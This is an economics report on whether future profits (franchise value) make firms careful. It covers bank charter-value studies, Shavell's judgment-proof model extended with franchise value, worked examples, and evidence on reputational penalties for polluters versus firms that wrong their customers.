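# Franchise value and harm to others: why future profits restrain only the risks a firm bears itself

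## What franchise value is and why it is said to make firms careful

Franchise value is the present value of the profits a firm expects to earn if it keeps operating. Banking papers also call it charter value, after the charter, the license a bank needs to open. Since the 1980s, economists who study banks have argued that a firm with a lot of franchise value takes fewer risks, because a firm that fails loses its future profits as well as the money already in it. This argument is called the franchise-value hypothesis. For bank regulators, it is mainly an argument about competition, since rules that let in rivals and push profits down may make banks less safe if high profits keep them prudent. More recently, some people have offered it as a reason to let a few frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, earn monopoly profits.

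Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, count as profit only what remains after all costs, including the cost of capital, which is the return investors need to keep their money in the business. Economists call this surplus rent. A bakery that earns its owner only what her money would have earned elsewhere has no rent, and so no franchise value, however long she plans to stay open. If she could sell the ovens for what they are worth to her, she would lose nothing by closing. Firms usually earn rent because they have few competitors or because new ones cannot easily enter. American banks earned it for decades because the law kept other banks out of their territory. Some still earn it because they are better run than their neighbors, or because they know things about their borrowers that other lenders don't.

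Suppose a firm expects $10 million of rent a year and investors discount future money at 10 percent a year. Next year's $10 million is worth about $9.1 million today, and the following year's about $8.3 million. If the rent continues forever, the firm's franchise value is $10 million divided by 0.10, or $100 million. The value drops to about $61 million if the firm expects rivals to catch up after ten years, and to about $25 million if it expects them to catch up after three. A firm with very high profits this year can therefore have rather little franchise value if it expects those profits to end soon.

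Outsiders have to estimate franchise value because it does not appear in a firm's accounts. They usually compare the firm's market value with what it would cost to rebuild the firm. In an example from Demsetz and her coauthors, a bank whose assets have a market value of $520 million and a replacement cost of $500 million has a franchise value of $20 million, or 4 percent of replacement cost. For the whole US banking system in 2023, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2024) cites an estimate of about $1.7 trillion, which covers only the value of being able to attract cheap deposits.

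### Why an insured bank might gamble

The hypothesis came out of a problem with deposit insurance. When the government guarantees deposits, depositors have little reason to ask whether their bank is sound, so they do not demand higher interest from a riskier bank or withdraw their money when it starts making very risky loans. If the insurer also charges every bank the same rate, a bank pays nothing extra for taking more risk. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

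The bank's owners also have limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suarez (1994) formalizes this in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, where the owners' payoff cannot fall below zero.

A made-up bank shows how the two work together. It has $100 million of assets, funded by $95 million from insured depositors and $5 million from the owners. Ignoring interest, the owners still have their $5 million at the end of the year if the bank plays safe. The bank can instead put everything into a venture with even odds of turning the assets into $120 million or $70 million. The venture loses $5 million on average, but the owners get $25 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. That averages $12.5 million, which is $7.5 million more than they get by playing safe. The deposit insurer pays for the difference, because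 it must cover the depositors' $25 million shortfall if the venture fails.

Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, objected that this standard account leaves out the charter. A bank that becomes insolvent loses the right to go on earning profits. When the owners take that loss into account, their best policy can be either extreme caution or extreme risk, depending on what the charter is worth. Marcus argued that gambling is more likely to be the better choice as the charter's value falls, so deregulation that lets in new competitors could cause more insolvencies unless governments offset this effect.

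If the made-up bank also has a franchise value, it loses that value when the venture fails. The gamble still gains the owners $7.5 million on average, but it has a one-in-two chance of wiping out the franchise. The owners will therefore prefer safety if the franchise is worth more than $15 million, and gamble with everything if it is worth less.

Marcus treated the value of the charter as a given number, and so did Keeley, whose work comes next. Suarez derived it, by letting the bank choose again every year for as long as it stays solvent. His equation for the value of an open bank, *v*, is

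v = max [ Π(y) + Φ(y) · v / (1 + r) ]

where *y* is the bank's choice of deposits, capital and portfolio risk, Π(y) is the profit it expects this period, Φ(y) is the probability that it ends the period solvent, and *r* is the interest rate. More risk can raise Π, because of the floor under the owners' losses, but it lowers Φ, and the price of a lower Φ is proportional to *v*. Two things follow. Under perfect competition *v* is zero, and the threat of closing the bank has no effect on its owners at all. And banks in the model tend to jump from safe to risky instead of drifting, so a small further fall in profits can tip many of them over at once. Suarez suggests that this may be why solvency problems appeared so suddenly in the 1980s.

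### What the bank studies found

American deposit insurance dates from the 1930s and caused little trouble for most of its first fifty years. By Suarez's count, bank failures then rose from fewer than 2 a year in the 1970s to roughly 130 a year between 1982 and 1991. If deposit insurance tempts banks to gamble, why did failures take so long to rise?

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that charter values had been restraining banks from taking risks. He argued that more competition lowered those values, and banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital, both of which made default more likely. In the 1988 working-paper version, he tested this on 85 large bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986, comparing banks with each other as well as over time. He found the expected link between lower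 charter values and greater risk. In Furlong and Kwan's summary in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2005), the fall in charter values accompanied a rise in measures of bank risk, and therefore in the federal insurer's potential losses.

Demsetz and her coauthors studied the same question in later years, using 938 yearly observations of more than 100 publicly traded bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. Their broadest measure of risk was how much a company's stock return varied from week to week. They measured franchise value at the start of each year, before the risk it was supposed to explain, and adjusted for the company's size and for income growth in the states where it operated. An extra percentage point of franchise value was associated with about 3.6 percent less risk, so a company with franchise value equal to 5 percent of its assets would be about 18 percent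 less risky than a similar company with none. Looking only at changes within each company over time, they estimated about 2.9 percent less risk per point.

Companies with more franchise value kept their risk lower by holding more capital and spreading their loans across more kinds of borrower. They did not lend less or shift away from commercial and industrial loans, which are relatively risky.

An 18 percent reduction is worthwhile but modest, and franchise value of 5 percent of assets is high in a sample where the average was 2 percent. The method is also imperfect, because a bank that investors already distrust will have a low and volatile share price, and measuring the price a few months earlier only partly solves this problem.

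Later samples give the hypothesis less support. Furlong and Kwan studied 1986 to 2003 and found that the restraining effect was solid in the early years but weaker later, even though average charter values had risen considerably. They think stricter capital rules and more watchful investors had begun to provide some of the restraint. In *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, De Nicolò (2025) rejects the hypothesis for a large sample of US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, in which higher franchise value predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. He also finds that rents from government guarantees raise franchise value, just as rents from pricing power do. That may be part of the explanation (this is a guess), since an owner whose shares are valuable because the government is expected to step in has less reason to fear failure. His theoretical models still contain the incentive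 that Marcus described, but in them the banks with the most to lose are not necessarily the safest.

Central banks still repeat the idea, but cautiously. The San Francisco Fed wrote in 2024 that franchise value "could" discourage risk-taking, and the European Central Bank wrote in 2025 that it "may". This caution seems about right, because the incentive is real but its size depends on the period and on where the profits come from.

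### Whose risk the economists measured

These results all concern the bank's own risk, as measured by how volatile its shares are, how much capital it holds, and how likely it is to fail. None of these measures includes the harm a failure does to others.

This matters less in banking than it might, because insolvency both takes the charter from the owners and leaves the insurer to cover the losses. An owner who avoids insolvency for selfish reasons therefore protects the insurer as well. The savings and loan associations of the 1980s, known as thrifts, show how the insurer can suffer when owners have little to lose. Thrifts lent mostly for home mortgages, which lost much of their value when interest rates rose sharply from late 1979 to 1981. Competition had already reduced thrifts' profits. With little capital or franchise value left to protect, many thrifts used insured deposits to buy junk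 bonds and commercial real estate. By March 1989 their insurer was insolvent by about $90 billion, according to Treasury estimates given in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989), and taxpayers eventually bailed out the insurer.

Even in banking, though, the size of the insurer's loss does not affect the owners' decision. If the made-up bank's assets fell to $40 million in the bad outcome instead of $70 million, the insurer would have to pay $55 million instead of $25 million. The owners would still get zero, so the franchise value needed to make them play safe would still be $15 million.

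Outside banking, a firm can harm others without losing its future profits. A factory can poison a river for twenty years and stay profitable throughout. Its franchise value, however large, protects the people downstream only if the poisoning would end those profits. The claim to test for any firm and any harm is therefore that future profits restrain a risk only if the harm would cost the firm those profits, and only up to their value.

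### How the law moves a loss back to the firm

The people downstream are third parties, meaning that the factory harms them though they have no dealings with it. They are not its customers, so they cannot stop buying from it. Their loss is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. The factory could reduce the loss by taking more care, which in this literature means spending money or effort to make an accident less likely or less harmful. But the people downstream would get most of the benefit of the factory's spending and effort.

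Courts can change that by making the firm pay damages under one of two basic rules. Under strict liability, the factory pays for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if the harm came from falling short of a required standard of care, such as by skipping a required inspection. A factory that did every inspection and leaked anyway would owe damages only under strict liability. Either rule can give a firm a reason to be careful that is separate from franchise value.

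Both rules are limited by the fact that a firm cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof if it is, or could be, unable to pay court-ordered damages in full. People often confuse this with limited liability, which is a separate limit on what the firm's shareholders owe.

Suppose a court orders a company with $300 million of assets and no debts to pay $1 billion. The victims can collect at most $300 million, because the company has nothing else to pay with. A pension fund that put $2 million into the company's shares loses that money, but limited liability prevents the victims from pursuing the fund for any of the missing $700 million. If a legislature abolished limited liability, the victims could go after the shareholders' other property, but they would still go short if the shareholders ran out of money too. A sole trader can therefore be judgment-proof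 without having limited liability, and a large corporation whose shareholders have full limited liability is not judgment-proof if the harm is small enough for it to pay.

Owners can lose franchise value without victims being able to collect it. Demsetz and her coauthors note that when a bank fails, the federal insurer usually looks for a buyer for the whole business to preserve the franchise. Even then, long-standing relationships with borrowers are unlikely to survive the sale intact. The same is presumably true of any firm whose future profits depend on its staff or reputation. Such a firm may stand to lose a lot from an accident but have very little left to compensate the victims.

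### The order in which to judge a firm

To judge whether future profits will keep a particular firm from causing a particular harm, a reader can ask the following questions in order. A bad enough answer to an early question makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. What would the owners lose if the firm closed? Their stake in a given accident, the amount they would lose if it happened, cannot be more than this. If the firm has no rents and little capital, there is nothing for the hypothesis to work with.
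2. Would this harm actually cause that loss? Customers who get hurt can leave. Strangers need a court or a regulator, or enough public anger to drive the customers away on their behalf.
3. How large is the harm next to everything the owners can lose? Past that point, a worse accident costs them no more than a milder one.
4. Would an insurer or a government pay instead? The made-up bank gambled because somebody else had promised to cover its depositors.
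5. Do the firm's rivals run the same risk? A government that would let one firm fail may rescue several that fail together, and one firm's accident can also damage competitors who had no part in it.

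## Calculate what the firm stands to lose and how much care that buys

The more a firm's owners would lose in an accident, the more it makes sense for them to spend on preventing one. How much more depends on how far the spending lowers the chance of an accident. Economists usually calculate this with the model in Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which covers people and firms that could do more harm than they can pay for. The model leaves out franchise value, but it is easy to add.

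### Care when a firm cannot pay

A firm in Shavell's model chooses how much care to take. Call the cost of that care x and the probability of an accident p(x). The probability falls as the firm spends more, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does a fixed amount of harm, H. The total cost to society is then the care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)H

Shavell calls the level of care that minimizes this sum the efficient level. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents a dollar of expected harm, and any further spending would cost more than the expected harm it prevented.

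Under strict liability, a firm that can pay for all of H minimizes the same sum, so it chooses the efficient level of care out of self-interest. A firm with assets y worth less than H can pay only y, so it minimizes x + p(x)y, and the size of H doesn't affect its choice. In Shavell's example, someone who owns $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. He shows that injurers take no care if they own little enough, and that above that point they take more care the more they own.

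A negligence rule does somewhat better in his model because a firm that meets the required standard pays nothing, so even some firms whose assets are smaller than the harm meet it. This advantage may disappear in court, because a careless firm can argue that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. When Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) added this defense to the basic model in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, firms that could not pay in full took no more care under negligence than under strict liability.

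### Adding franchise value

Shavell's injurers can lose only the assets they already own. To include future profits as well, we need five quantities:

- A is what the owners would have left if the firm sold its other assets and paid its debts.
- V is the franchise value.
- H is the harm to other people.
- a is the share of H that the firm must pay.
- b is the share of V that the accident itself destroys, for example because customers leave or a regulator withdraws a license.

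The owners' stake in the accident is then

S = min(aH + bV, A + V)

and the firm chooses x to minimize x + p(x)S. This formula is the report's own extension of Shavell's model, so the numbers that follow illustrate the reasoning and are not anyone's findings.

The first term, aH + bV, is what the accident would cost owners who could afford it. The second, A + V, is everything they have. They lose whichever is smaller. If the firm has no franchise value and must pay for all the harm, the formula reduces to Shavell's.

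The socially best level of care still minimizes x + p(x)H, provided that the firm's lost profits pass to rivals. If a bakery burns down and its customers go to the one next door, the neighbor gains roughly the profits that the owner loses. If nobody could replace the firm, its customers would also lose, and H would have to include their loss.

If a firm may escape liability altogether, one has to work out the owners' loss in each outcome and then take the average. Using the chance of liability as *a* can overstate the loss. Suppose the owners have $500 billion in total, an accident would do $5,000 billion of harm, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a court holds the firm liable for all of it. Otherwise the owners lose nothing. Setting *a* to 0.1 gives a stake of $500 billion. But the owners would lose their $500 billion only one time in ten, so their average loss is $50 billion. Dari-Mattiacci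 and Mangan call a firm that may escape liability altogether a "disappearing defendant", and separate this problem from that of a firm with too little money to pay for the harm.

The formula can also understate how much a firm short of cash stands to lose. Suppose a firm has $400 billion of franchise value and $100 billion of other assets, and owes $150 billion in damages for an accident that doesn't drive away customers. If investors will lend it the remaining $50 billion against its future profits, the owners lose $150 billion, as the formula implies. If nobody will lend, the firm fails and the owners may lose all $500 billion.

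### A worked example

To get from a stake to an amount of care, we need to know how quickly spending reduces the risk. A convenient assumption is

p(x) = p0 · exp(−kx)

where p0 is the probability of an accident if the firm takes no care, and k measures how well care works. Let p0 be 2 percent and k be 0.5 per $1 billion, which means that each extra billion removes about 39 percent of whatever risk remains. Let the accident do $5,000 billion of harm to others.

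The owners keep spending until the last dollar of care reduces their own expected loss by one dollar. That happens when k · p(x) · S = 1. The remaining risk is therefore 1/(kS), and the care that gets the firm there is ln(k · p0 · S)/k. These are the results for several stakes:

| Owners' stake | Care the firm buys | Remaining risk | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion or less | none | 2% | $100 billion |
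| $250 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.8% | $40 billion |
| $500 billion | $3.2 billion | 0.4% | $20 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $4.6 billion | 0.2% | $10 billion |
| $5,000 billion (the full harm) | $7.8 billion | 0.04% | $2 billion |

The last row is the efficient level, because there the owners would lose as much as everyone else.

In this example, doubling what an owner stands to lose halves the remaining risk, at every level above $100 billion. An owner with $500 billion to lose leaves one-fifth of the risk that an owner with $100 billion to lose would leave. This supports the argument that franchise value makes firms more careful, even when the victims are strangers, as long as an accident would cost the owners that much.

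But the remaining risk is still ten times the efficient level. To reach that level, the firm with $500 billion at stake would have to spend another $4.6 billion. This would reduce the expected harm to others by $18 billion but the owners' expected loss by only $1.8 billion, so they would not spend the money.

In the first row, the owners spend nothing on care even though they could lose $100 billion, because the probability of losing it is small. With that stake, the first dollar of care reduces their expected loss by exactly one dollar, and with a smaller stake it reduces it by less. A real firm would presumably still take precautions that cost almost nothing. It would also have other reasons for care, such as protecting its own staff.

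The problem is worse for rarer accidents. If the starting risk were 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, a firm would spend nothing on care unless it stood to lose more than $1,000 billion. The firm with $500 billion to lose would leave the risk at 0.2 percent, even though spending $3.2 billion to reduce it to 0.04 percent would be best for society.

How well these results apply to a real firm depends on the shape of p(x), which nobody is likely to know for an accident that has never happened. Doubling the stake halves the risk here because the curve is exponential. If later precautions achieved less, as with p(x) = p0/(1 + kx), it would take four times the stake to halve the risk. Whatever the curve, a larger stake never leads the firm to take less care, and a stake smaller than the harm never leads it to take more than the efficient amount. Both statements hold as long as the firm can affect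 only the probability of the accident and care doesn't use up money the firm needs for something else.

A negligence rule would not induce efficient care in this example either. Suppose the law required the efficient $7.8 billion of care and the owners' whole loss came through the courts, so that they would lose nothing if they met the standard. Meeting it would cost them $7.8 billion. Ignoring it would cost them $3.2 billion of care plus an expected loss of $2 billion, or $5.2 billion in total. They would need about $1,840 billion at stake before they preferred to comply. Assuming that compliance protects the whole stake is also generous to the rule, because customers who leave after a disaster may not care whether the firm met the legal standard, so part of the stake would probably remain at risk.

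### Why owners ignore how bad the accident would be

So far the firm could only make the accident less likely. Suppose it could also install a safeguard that would reduce the harm from $5,000 billion to $1,000 billion. At a 0.4 percent risk of an accident, the safeguard would be worth $16 billion to the people who might be harmed. But it would be worth nothing to the owners if an accident of either size would wipe out their $500 billion, just as the size of the insurer's loss made no difference to the owners of the made-up bank.

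A firm whose owners would survive the accident has some reason to limit its severity, but only in proportion to *a*, the share of the harm the firm pays. Suppose the same firm must pay 1 percent of a $5,000 billion harm and would lose half of its $400 billion franchise. It stands to lose $50 billion plus $200 billion, or $250 billion, and takes enough care to reduce the risk of an accident to 0.8 percent. Reducing the harm to $1,000 billion would save the firm $40 billion in damages if the accident happened. At a 0.8 percent risk, that reduction is worth about $320 million to the owners in advance and about $32 billion to everybody else.

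*Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows how the result changes with the kind of precaution. A ship's owner can buy better navigation equipment, which makes a wreck less likely, or lifeboats, which make a wreck less deadly but no less likely. Shavell's model covers only precautions like the navigation equipment. For precautions like lifeboats, the paper finds that the owner takes either the efficient amount or none at all. If he plans to be able to pay for the harm, every reduction in it saves him money. If he plans to go bankrupt after an accident, he would lose everything he has with or without lifeboats, so he saves their cost.

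Their most surprising result is that a firm that can choose both kinds of precaution separately may buy no lifeboats and too much navigation equipment. Since it has done nothing to limit the damage, an accident would cost it more than it should, and it tries harder to avoid one.

Suppose, in the worked example, that the measure that cuts the harm to $1,000 billion costs $1 billion, and that the firm must pay for all the harm it can afford but loses no franchise value unless it fails. Society would want the firm to buy the measure and spend another $4.6 billion on prevention, which would leave a 0.2 percent risk. Owners with $1,500 billion could pay for the smaller harm in full, but it is cheaper for them to skip the measure, spend $5.4 billion on prevention and accept bankruptcy if the accident happens. The accident is then less likely, at about 0.13 percent, but the expected harm to others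 is $6.7 billion instead of $2 billion. The owners would need about $1,650 billion before they bought the measure, well above the $1,000 billion of harm it would leave.

For owners with only $500 billion, the firm spends too little on prevention and nothing on limiting the damage.

Some precautions make an accident both less likely and less harmful, as when a driver slows down. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that an injurer who cannot pay in full still takes some of this kind of care, though too little. The driver slows down to avoid a crash, and bystanders benefit because any crash that still happens does less damage.

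Safety budgets usually contain both kinds of spending, so someone who judges a firm by its total budget could easily miss the difference. A valuable franchise is a reason to expect inspections and tests that make a disaster less likely. It is a much weaker reason to expect containment walls or evacuation plans for the people next door, especially if the disaster would put the firm out of business with or without them.

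### Can having too little money make a firm more careful?

Shavell assumes that care does not use up the money from which the firm would pay damages. This fits a driver who pays attention to the road, but a railroad that installs crossing gates spends some of that money on them. T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that such spending can change Shavell's result, and Miceli and Segerson (2002) give a simpler version of his argument in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*.

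If a firm that cannot pay in full spends a dollar on care, it has one dollar less to pay the victims after an accident. The dollar therefore costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars on average, or 70 cents if the chance of an accident is 30 percent. In effect, the victims pay the rest. If this discount is large enough, the firm may spend more than the efficient amount on care.

Miceli and Segerson's equation implies that this happens only in a narrow range. After paying for care, the firm must have too little left to cover the damages, but the shortfall as a fraction of the damages must be smaller than the probability of an accident at the efficient level of care. If that probability is 10 percent and the damages are $100,000, the firm must have between $90,000 and $100,000 left. In the worked example the probability is 0.04 percent, so a firm facing $5,000 billion of damages would need between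 $4,998 billion and $5,000 billion left. With $500 billion, it still spends about $3.2 billion on care, whether or not that money comes out of the funds it would use to pay victims.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which is partly about AI developers, also concludes that the effect does not help against rare catastrophes. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest add, in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, that injurers take excessive care only with precautions that make an accident less likely, not with those that only limit the damage.

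### What a fear of going under adds

A better argument for expecting a lot of care is that if damages bankrupt a firm, its owners lose the franchise too, so their loss may be much larger than the harm the firm does. Trout notes that, other things equal, a firm that wants to survive takes more care as liability becomes more likely to make it insolvent.

Suppose the same firm, with $100 billion of other assets and $400 billion of franchise value, risks an accident that would do only $200 billion of harm. The firm must pay for all of the harm, and the scandal would also end its future profits. The owners therefore stand to lose $500 billion, two and a half times the harm. They spend $3.2 billion on care and leave a 0.4 percent risk, while the efficient choice would be to spend $1.4 billion and leave a 1 percent risk.

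So firms can do too much to protect other people as well as too little. If the harm is fixed, a firm does too much whenever S is larger than H. This is quite possible for a food company with a famous brand and a small outbreak of food poisoning, or for a profitable chemical plant that would lose its license after a modest leak. It cannot happen if the harm exceeds A + V, because the owners have no more than that to lose. When the harm is ten times everything they have, fear of bankruptcy can lead them at most to the 0.4 percent in the table.

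Fear of bankruptcy can also work against safety if the firm is more likely to fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor sales. Owners who expect to lose the franchise anyway have less reason to protect it from an accident. If the firm had an even chance of failing before any accident could happen, and its owners would then have nothing left to lose, their expected stake would fall from $500 billion to $250 billion, and they would leave twice the risk. (This assumes that the danger to others remains after the owners have lost their money, for instance because a new owner keeps the plant running.)

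A struggling firm may also need its cash to survive. Suppose each extra $1 billion spent on care raised the chance of running out of money by 0.1 percentage points. For owners with $500 billion to lose, this would add an expected cost of $0.5 billion to every $1 billion of care. They would stop spending at $2.4 billion and leave a 0.6 percent risk.

In that situation, a more valuable franchise does less to reduce risk than the earlier table suggests. It gives the owners more to lose in an accident, but also more to lose by running out of money. However valuable the franchise became, they would not bring the risk below 0.2 percent. I think this weakness of the franchise-value argument is underrated, since firms that expect large future profits can be very short of money today.

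Pollution data suggest that firms take less care when they are short of money. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US firms had more spills when their cash flow was low or had been low before. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, studied about 350 US firms that went bankrupt and found that they released pollutants above their permitted limits 50 percent more often as bankruptcy approached. Their compliance recovered after they filed.

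Whether the fear of failure makes a firm more or less careful depends on what is most likely to put it out of business. If it has steady profits and plenty of cash, and an accident is the main thing that could ruin it, its owners have good reason to be careful, perhaps more careful than a small accident warrants. If it needs to raise new money every year or is losing customers to a rival, safety spending competes with whatever keeps it in business. If it faces both dangers, the effect depends on whether another dollar spent on safety reduces the chance of a ruinous accident more than it raises the chance of running out of money.

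### Market value is not the stake

The owners of a company worth $1,000 billion have $1,000 billion to lose, but most accidents would not take all of it, so a firm's stake is usually smaller than its market value. The market value of the shares is roughly A + V. This is the upper limit on the stake, and the formula uses it only if aH + bV is larger.

Suppose the company has $100 billion of other assets and $900 billion of franchise value. An accident would do $5,000 billion of harm, and the courts would make the company pay 0.2 percent of that, or $10 billion. It would also lose a tenth of its franchise value, or $90 billion. Its stake is therefore $100 billion, and in the worked example a firm with that stake spends nothing on care and leaves the risk at 2 percent. Someone who used its $1,000 billion market value as the stake would expect it to spend $4.6 billion on care and reduce the risk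 to 0.2 percent, a tenth of the actual risk.

The value of *a* can plausibly be small. Victims may be unable to prove who harmed them, or may find that suing costs more than they would get. The law sometimes caps liability too. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which at the time they wrote capped an onshore facility's liability at $350 million. Under such a cap, an owner worth $1,000 billion would owe no more in damages than one worth $1 billion.

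A share price also measures what the firm is worth today, but the firm would lose what it is worth on the day of the accident. A firm whose rivals are catching up can therefore become less careful as its years of high profit near their end, even if its share price was high when people first relied on the firm.

### More care does not mean less risky activity

To estimate how much danger a firm creates, we need to know its activity level, meaning how much of the risky activity it undertakes, as well as how much care it takes. A trucking company that trains its drivers well can still cause more crashes than a careless competitor if it drives ten times as many miles.

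Shavell separates the decision to undertake a dangerous activity from the decision about how much to spend on safety, and a firm can get either wrong. In his example, an electric utility with assets of only $100 million may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Building the plant may itself be a mistake, and the utility may then also spend too little on its safety.

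In the worked example, owners with a $500 billion stake expect to spend $3.2 billion on care and lose $2 billion, so the project costs them $5.2 billion. They will go ahead if it earns more than that before these costs. The cost to society is $23.2 billion, which is the same $3.2 billion of care plus $20 billion of expected harm to others. If the project earns $15 billion and nobody else benefits from it, the owners gain $9.8 billion and society as a whole loses $8.2 billion.

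That project would be worth doing if the firm took efficient care, since care and expected harm would then total only $9.8 billion. A project that earned $8 billion would not be worth doing even with efficient care, but the owners would still make money from it.

A negligence rule does not solve this problem even when the firm can pay for all the harm it causes. As Shavell explains, a firm that meets the required standard owes nothing for the accidents it still causes, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how much to do. Safety regulation has the same gap if it only governs how firms operate. Strict liability would close the gap for a firm with enough assets, because each new project would add to the damages it expects to pay.

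Whether a larger franchise makes a firm safer also depends on how many projects the firm runs. Suppose a firm doubles its franchise value and its other assets by running two of these projects instead of one, and an accident in either would cost the owners everything. The owners now have $1,000 billion at stake, so they spend $4.6 billion on precautions for each project, which reduces the risk of an accident in each from 0.4 to 0.2 percent. With two projects, the total risk is still about 0.4 percent, and the expected harm to other people is still $20 billion.

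## Establish who is hurt: customers or strangers

An accident destroys franchise value mainly by changing how people deal with the firm afterwards. Suppose an electroplating company coats parts for carmakers, and the coating starts to flake. The carmakers can demand a lower price or go elsewhere. A bank that hears about the flaking may charge the company more for its next loan, and suppliers may want cash before they deliver. The company then earns less or pays more, so its owners lose some of the profits they expected.

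Now suppose the coating is fine but the company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, use this case to explain why a bad reputation may do little to stop pollution. The dumping hurts fishermen downstream, who don't buy from the company and so can't take their business elsewhere. The company's customers could, but they have no direct reason to, because the dumping doesn't make the parts any worse.

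In the formula for the owners' stake, min(aH + bV, A + V), flaking parts raise *b*, the share of the franchise that the accident destroys. The dumping may leave *b* at zero, in which case the owners lose only aH, the part of the harm that courts and regulators make them pay for. As long as they can afford that payment, the size of their franchise does not affect their loss.

Suppose an accident does $20 billion of harm to strangers and the firm has to pay for a quarter of it. The owners lose $5 billion whether their franchise is worth $50 billion or $500 billion. If the victims were customers, and the firm lost a tenth of its franchise value when they left, the owners would lose $10 billion in total with the smaller franchise and $55 billion with the larger one. A valuable franchise therefore gives a firm more reason to avoid harming customers than to avoid harming strangers.

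Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, treats victims who are strangers to a firm separately from victims who are its customers. In the example he uses to introduce accident risk, an accident causes harm of 100 and has a 15 percent probability if the injurer takes no care. Spending 3 on care lowers the probability to 10 percent, which reduces expected harm by 5. If the victims are strangers and the injurer owes them nothing, it won't spend the 3.

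Suppose instead that the victims are customers, and that the product costs 50 to make. If customers know the risks, the careless firm's product costs them 65 in total, the price of 50 plus 15 of expected harm. A careful competitor has to charge 53, but its customers expect only 10 of harm, so its product costs them 63. The careful firm gets the business without help from the courts. If customers can't tell the firms apart, they compare 53 with 50 and buy from the careless one. Customers can punish a firm only for risks they know about, or for harm they later trace to it.

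### What polluters lose

Economists estimate a company's lost reputation from its share price. They work out how the shares usually move with the market, then compare that with how they moved when bad news came out. If the shares would normally have risen 1 percent that day but fell 1 percent instead, the difference of −2 percent is the abnormal return. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $200 million. If the company then pays $150 million in fines, damages and cleanup costs, the other $50 million is the estimated loss of reputation, meaning the lost sales and higher costs that investors expect.

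Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, used this method on companies that had broken environmental rules. They found that the losses in share value were about as large as the legal penalties, so little or none of the loss could be attributed to reputation.

According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Over the two days around the first press report, share values fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the report was about an allegation and 1.58 percent when it was about formal charges. The researchers compared the losses with the fines documented for 148 cases. When they excluded cases first reported as settlements, legal penalties accounted for about four-fifths of the loss, and the remaining fifth was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Companies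 that later paid larger fines lost more share value, but the type of harm made no clear difference.

The 1999 working paper, which covers 283 violations from 1980 to 1991, shows how the comparison works. It includes 77 cases in which the first news was an allegation or a charge and Karpoff and colleagues also knew the actual or potential legal penalty:

| Cases compared | Average fall in share value | Average legal penalty, as a share of the company's market value |
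|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 2.11% | 36.68% |
| Without five extreme cases | 2.05% | 2.85% |
| Only cases with a known actual penalty | 1.55% | 1.70% |

The first row is not very informative because a few huge lawsuits and cleanup claims dominate the average, and investors probably never expected the companies to pay those sums. The last row is the best comparison. Its two numbers are almost the same, and the difference is far from statistically significant. If anything, the legal costs are too low, because they leave out lawyers' fees and any profit the company lost by stopping the illegal activity.

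Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 analysis, got the same result, and then applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell by less than in the earlier period, and the average reputational penalty was still not statistically significant. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check, but it does show that the original result also held after the rise of social media and modern environmental campaigning.

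Polluters may still lose some reputation. If a fifth of a 1.6 percent fall came from lost reputation, a company worth $100 billion would lose about $300 million that way. That could pay for many inspections, but it is a small part of such a company's franchise value and too small to distinguish from zero in these studies.

### What firms lose when they wrong their customers

The results for fraud are very different. In a 1993 study by Karpoff and Lott, companies that had committed fraud lost an average of $60.8 million in share value. According to a University of Washington article about Karpoff's research, fines, restitution and other legal costs explained only 5.5 percent of that loss. The rest came from lost future sales or higher costs. A customer cheated by a supplier stops buying from it, and other customers who read about the fraud may do the same.

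Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who gets hurt, so a better comparison would hold the industry and the regulator fixed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) comes closer. It studies companies that the Financial Services Authority (then Britain's financial regulator) or the London Stock Exchange punished between 2001 and early 2011.

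Britain suited the study because investors there usually got all the news at once. The authorities normally said nothing until they had finished a case, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together, and private lawsuits by shareholders were practically unknown. American cases can last years, with an investigation, a finding, a fine and then private lawsuits, each of which may move the share price. The researchers started with 341 British cases and kept 40, after dropping those about individuals or unlisted companies and those in which news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or other company news came out at the same time.

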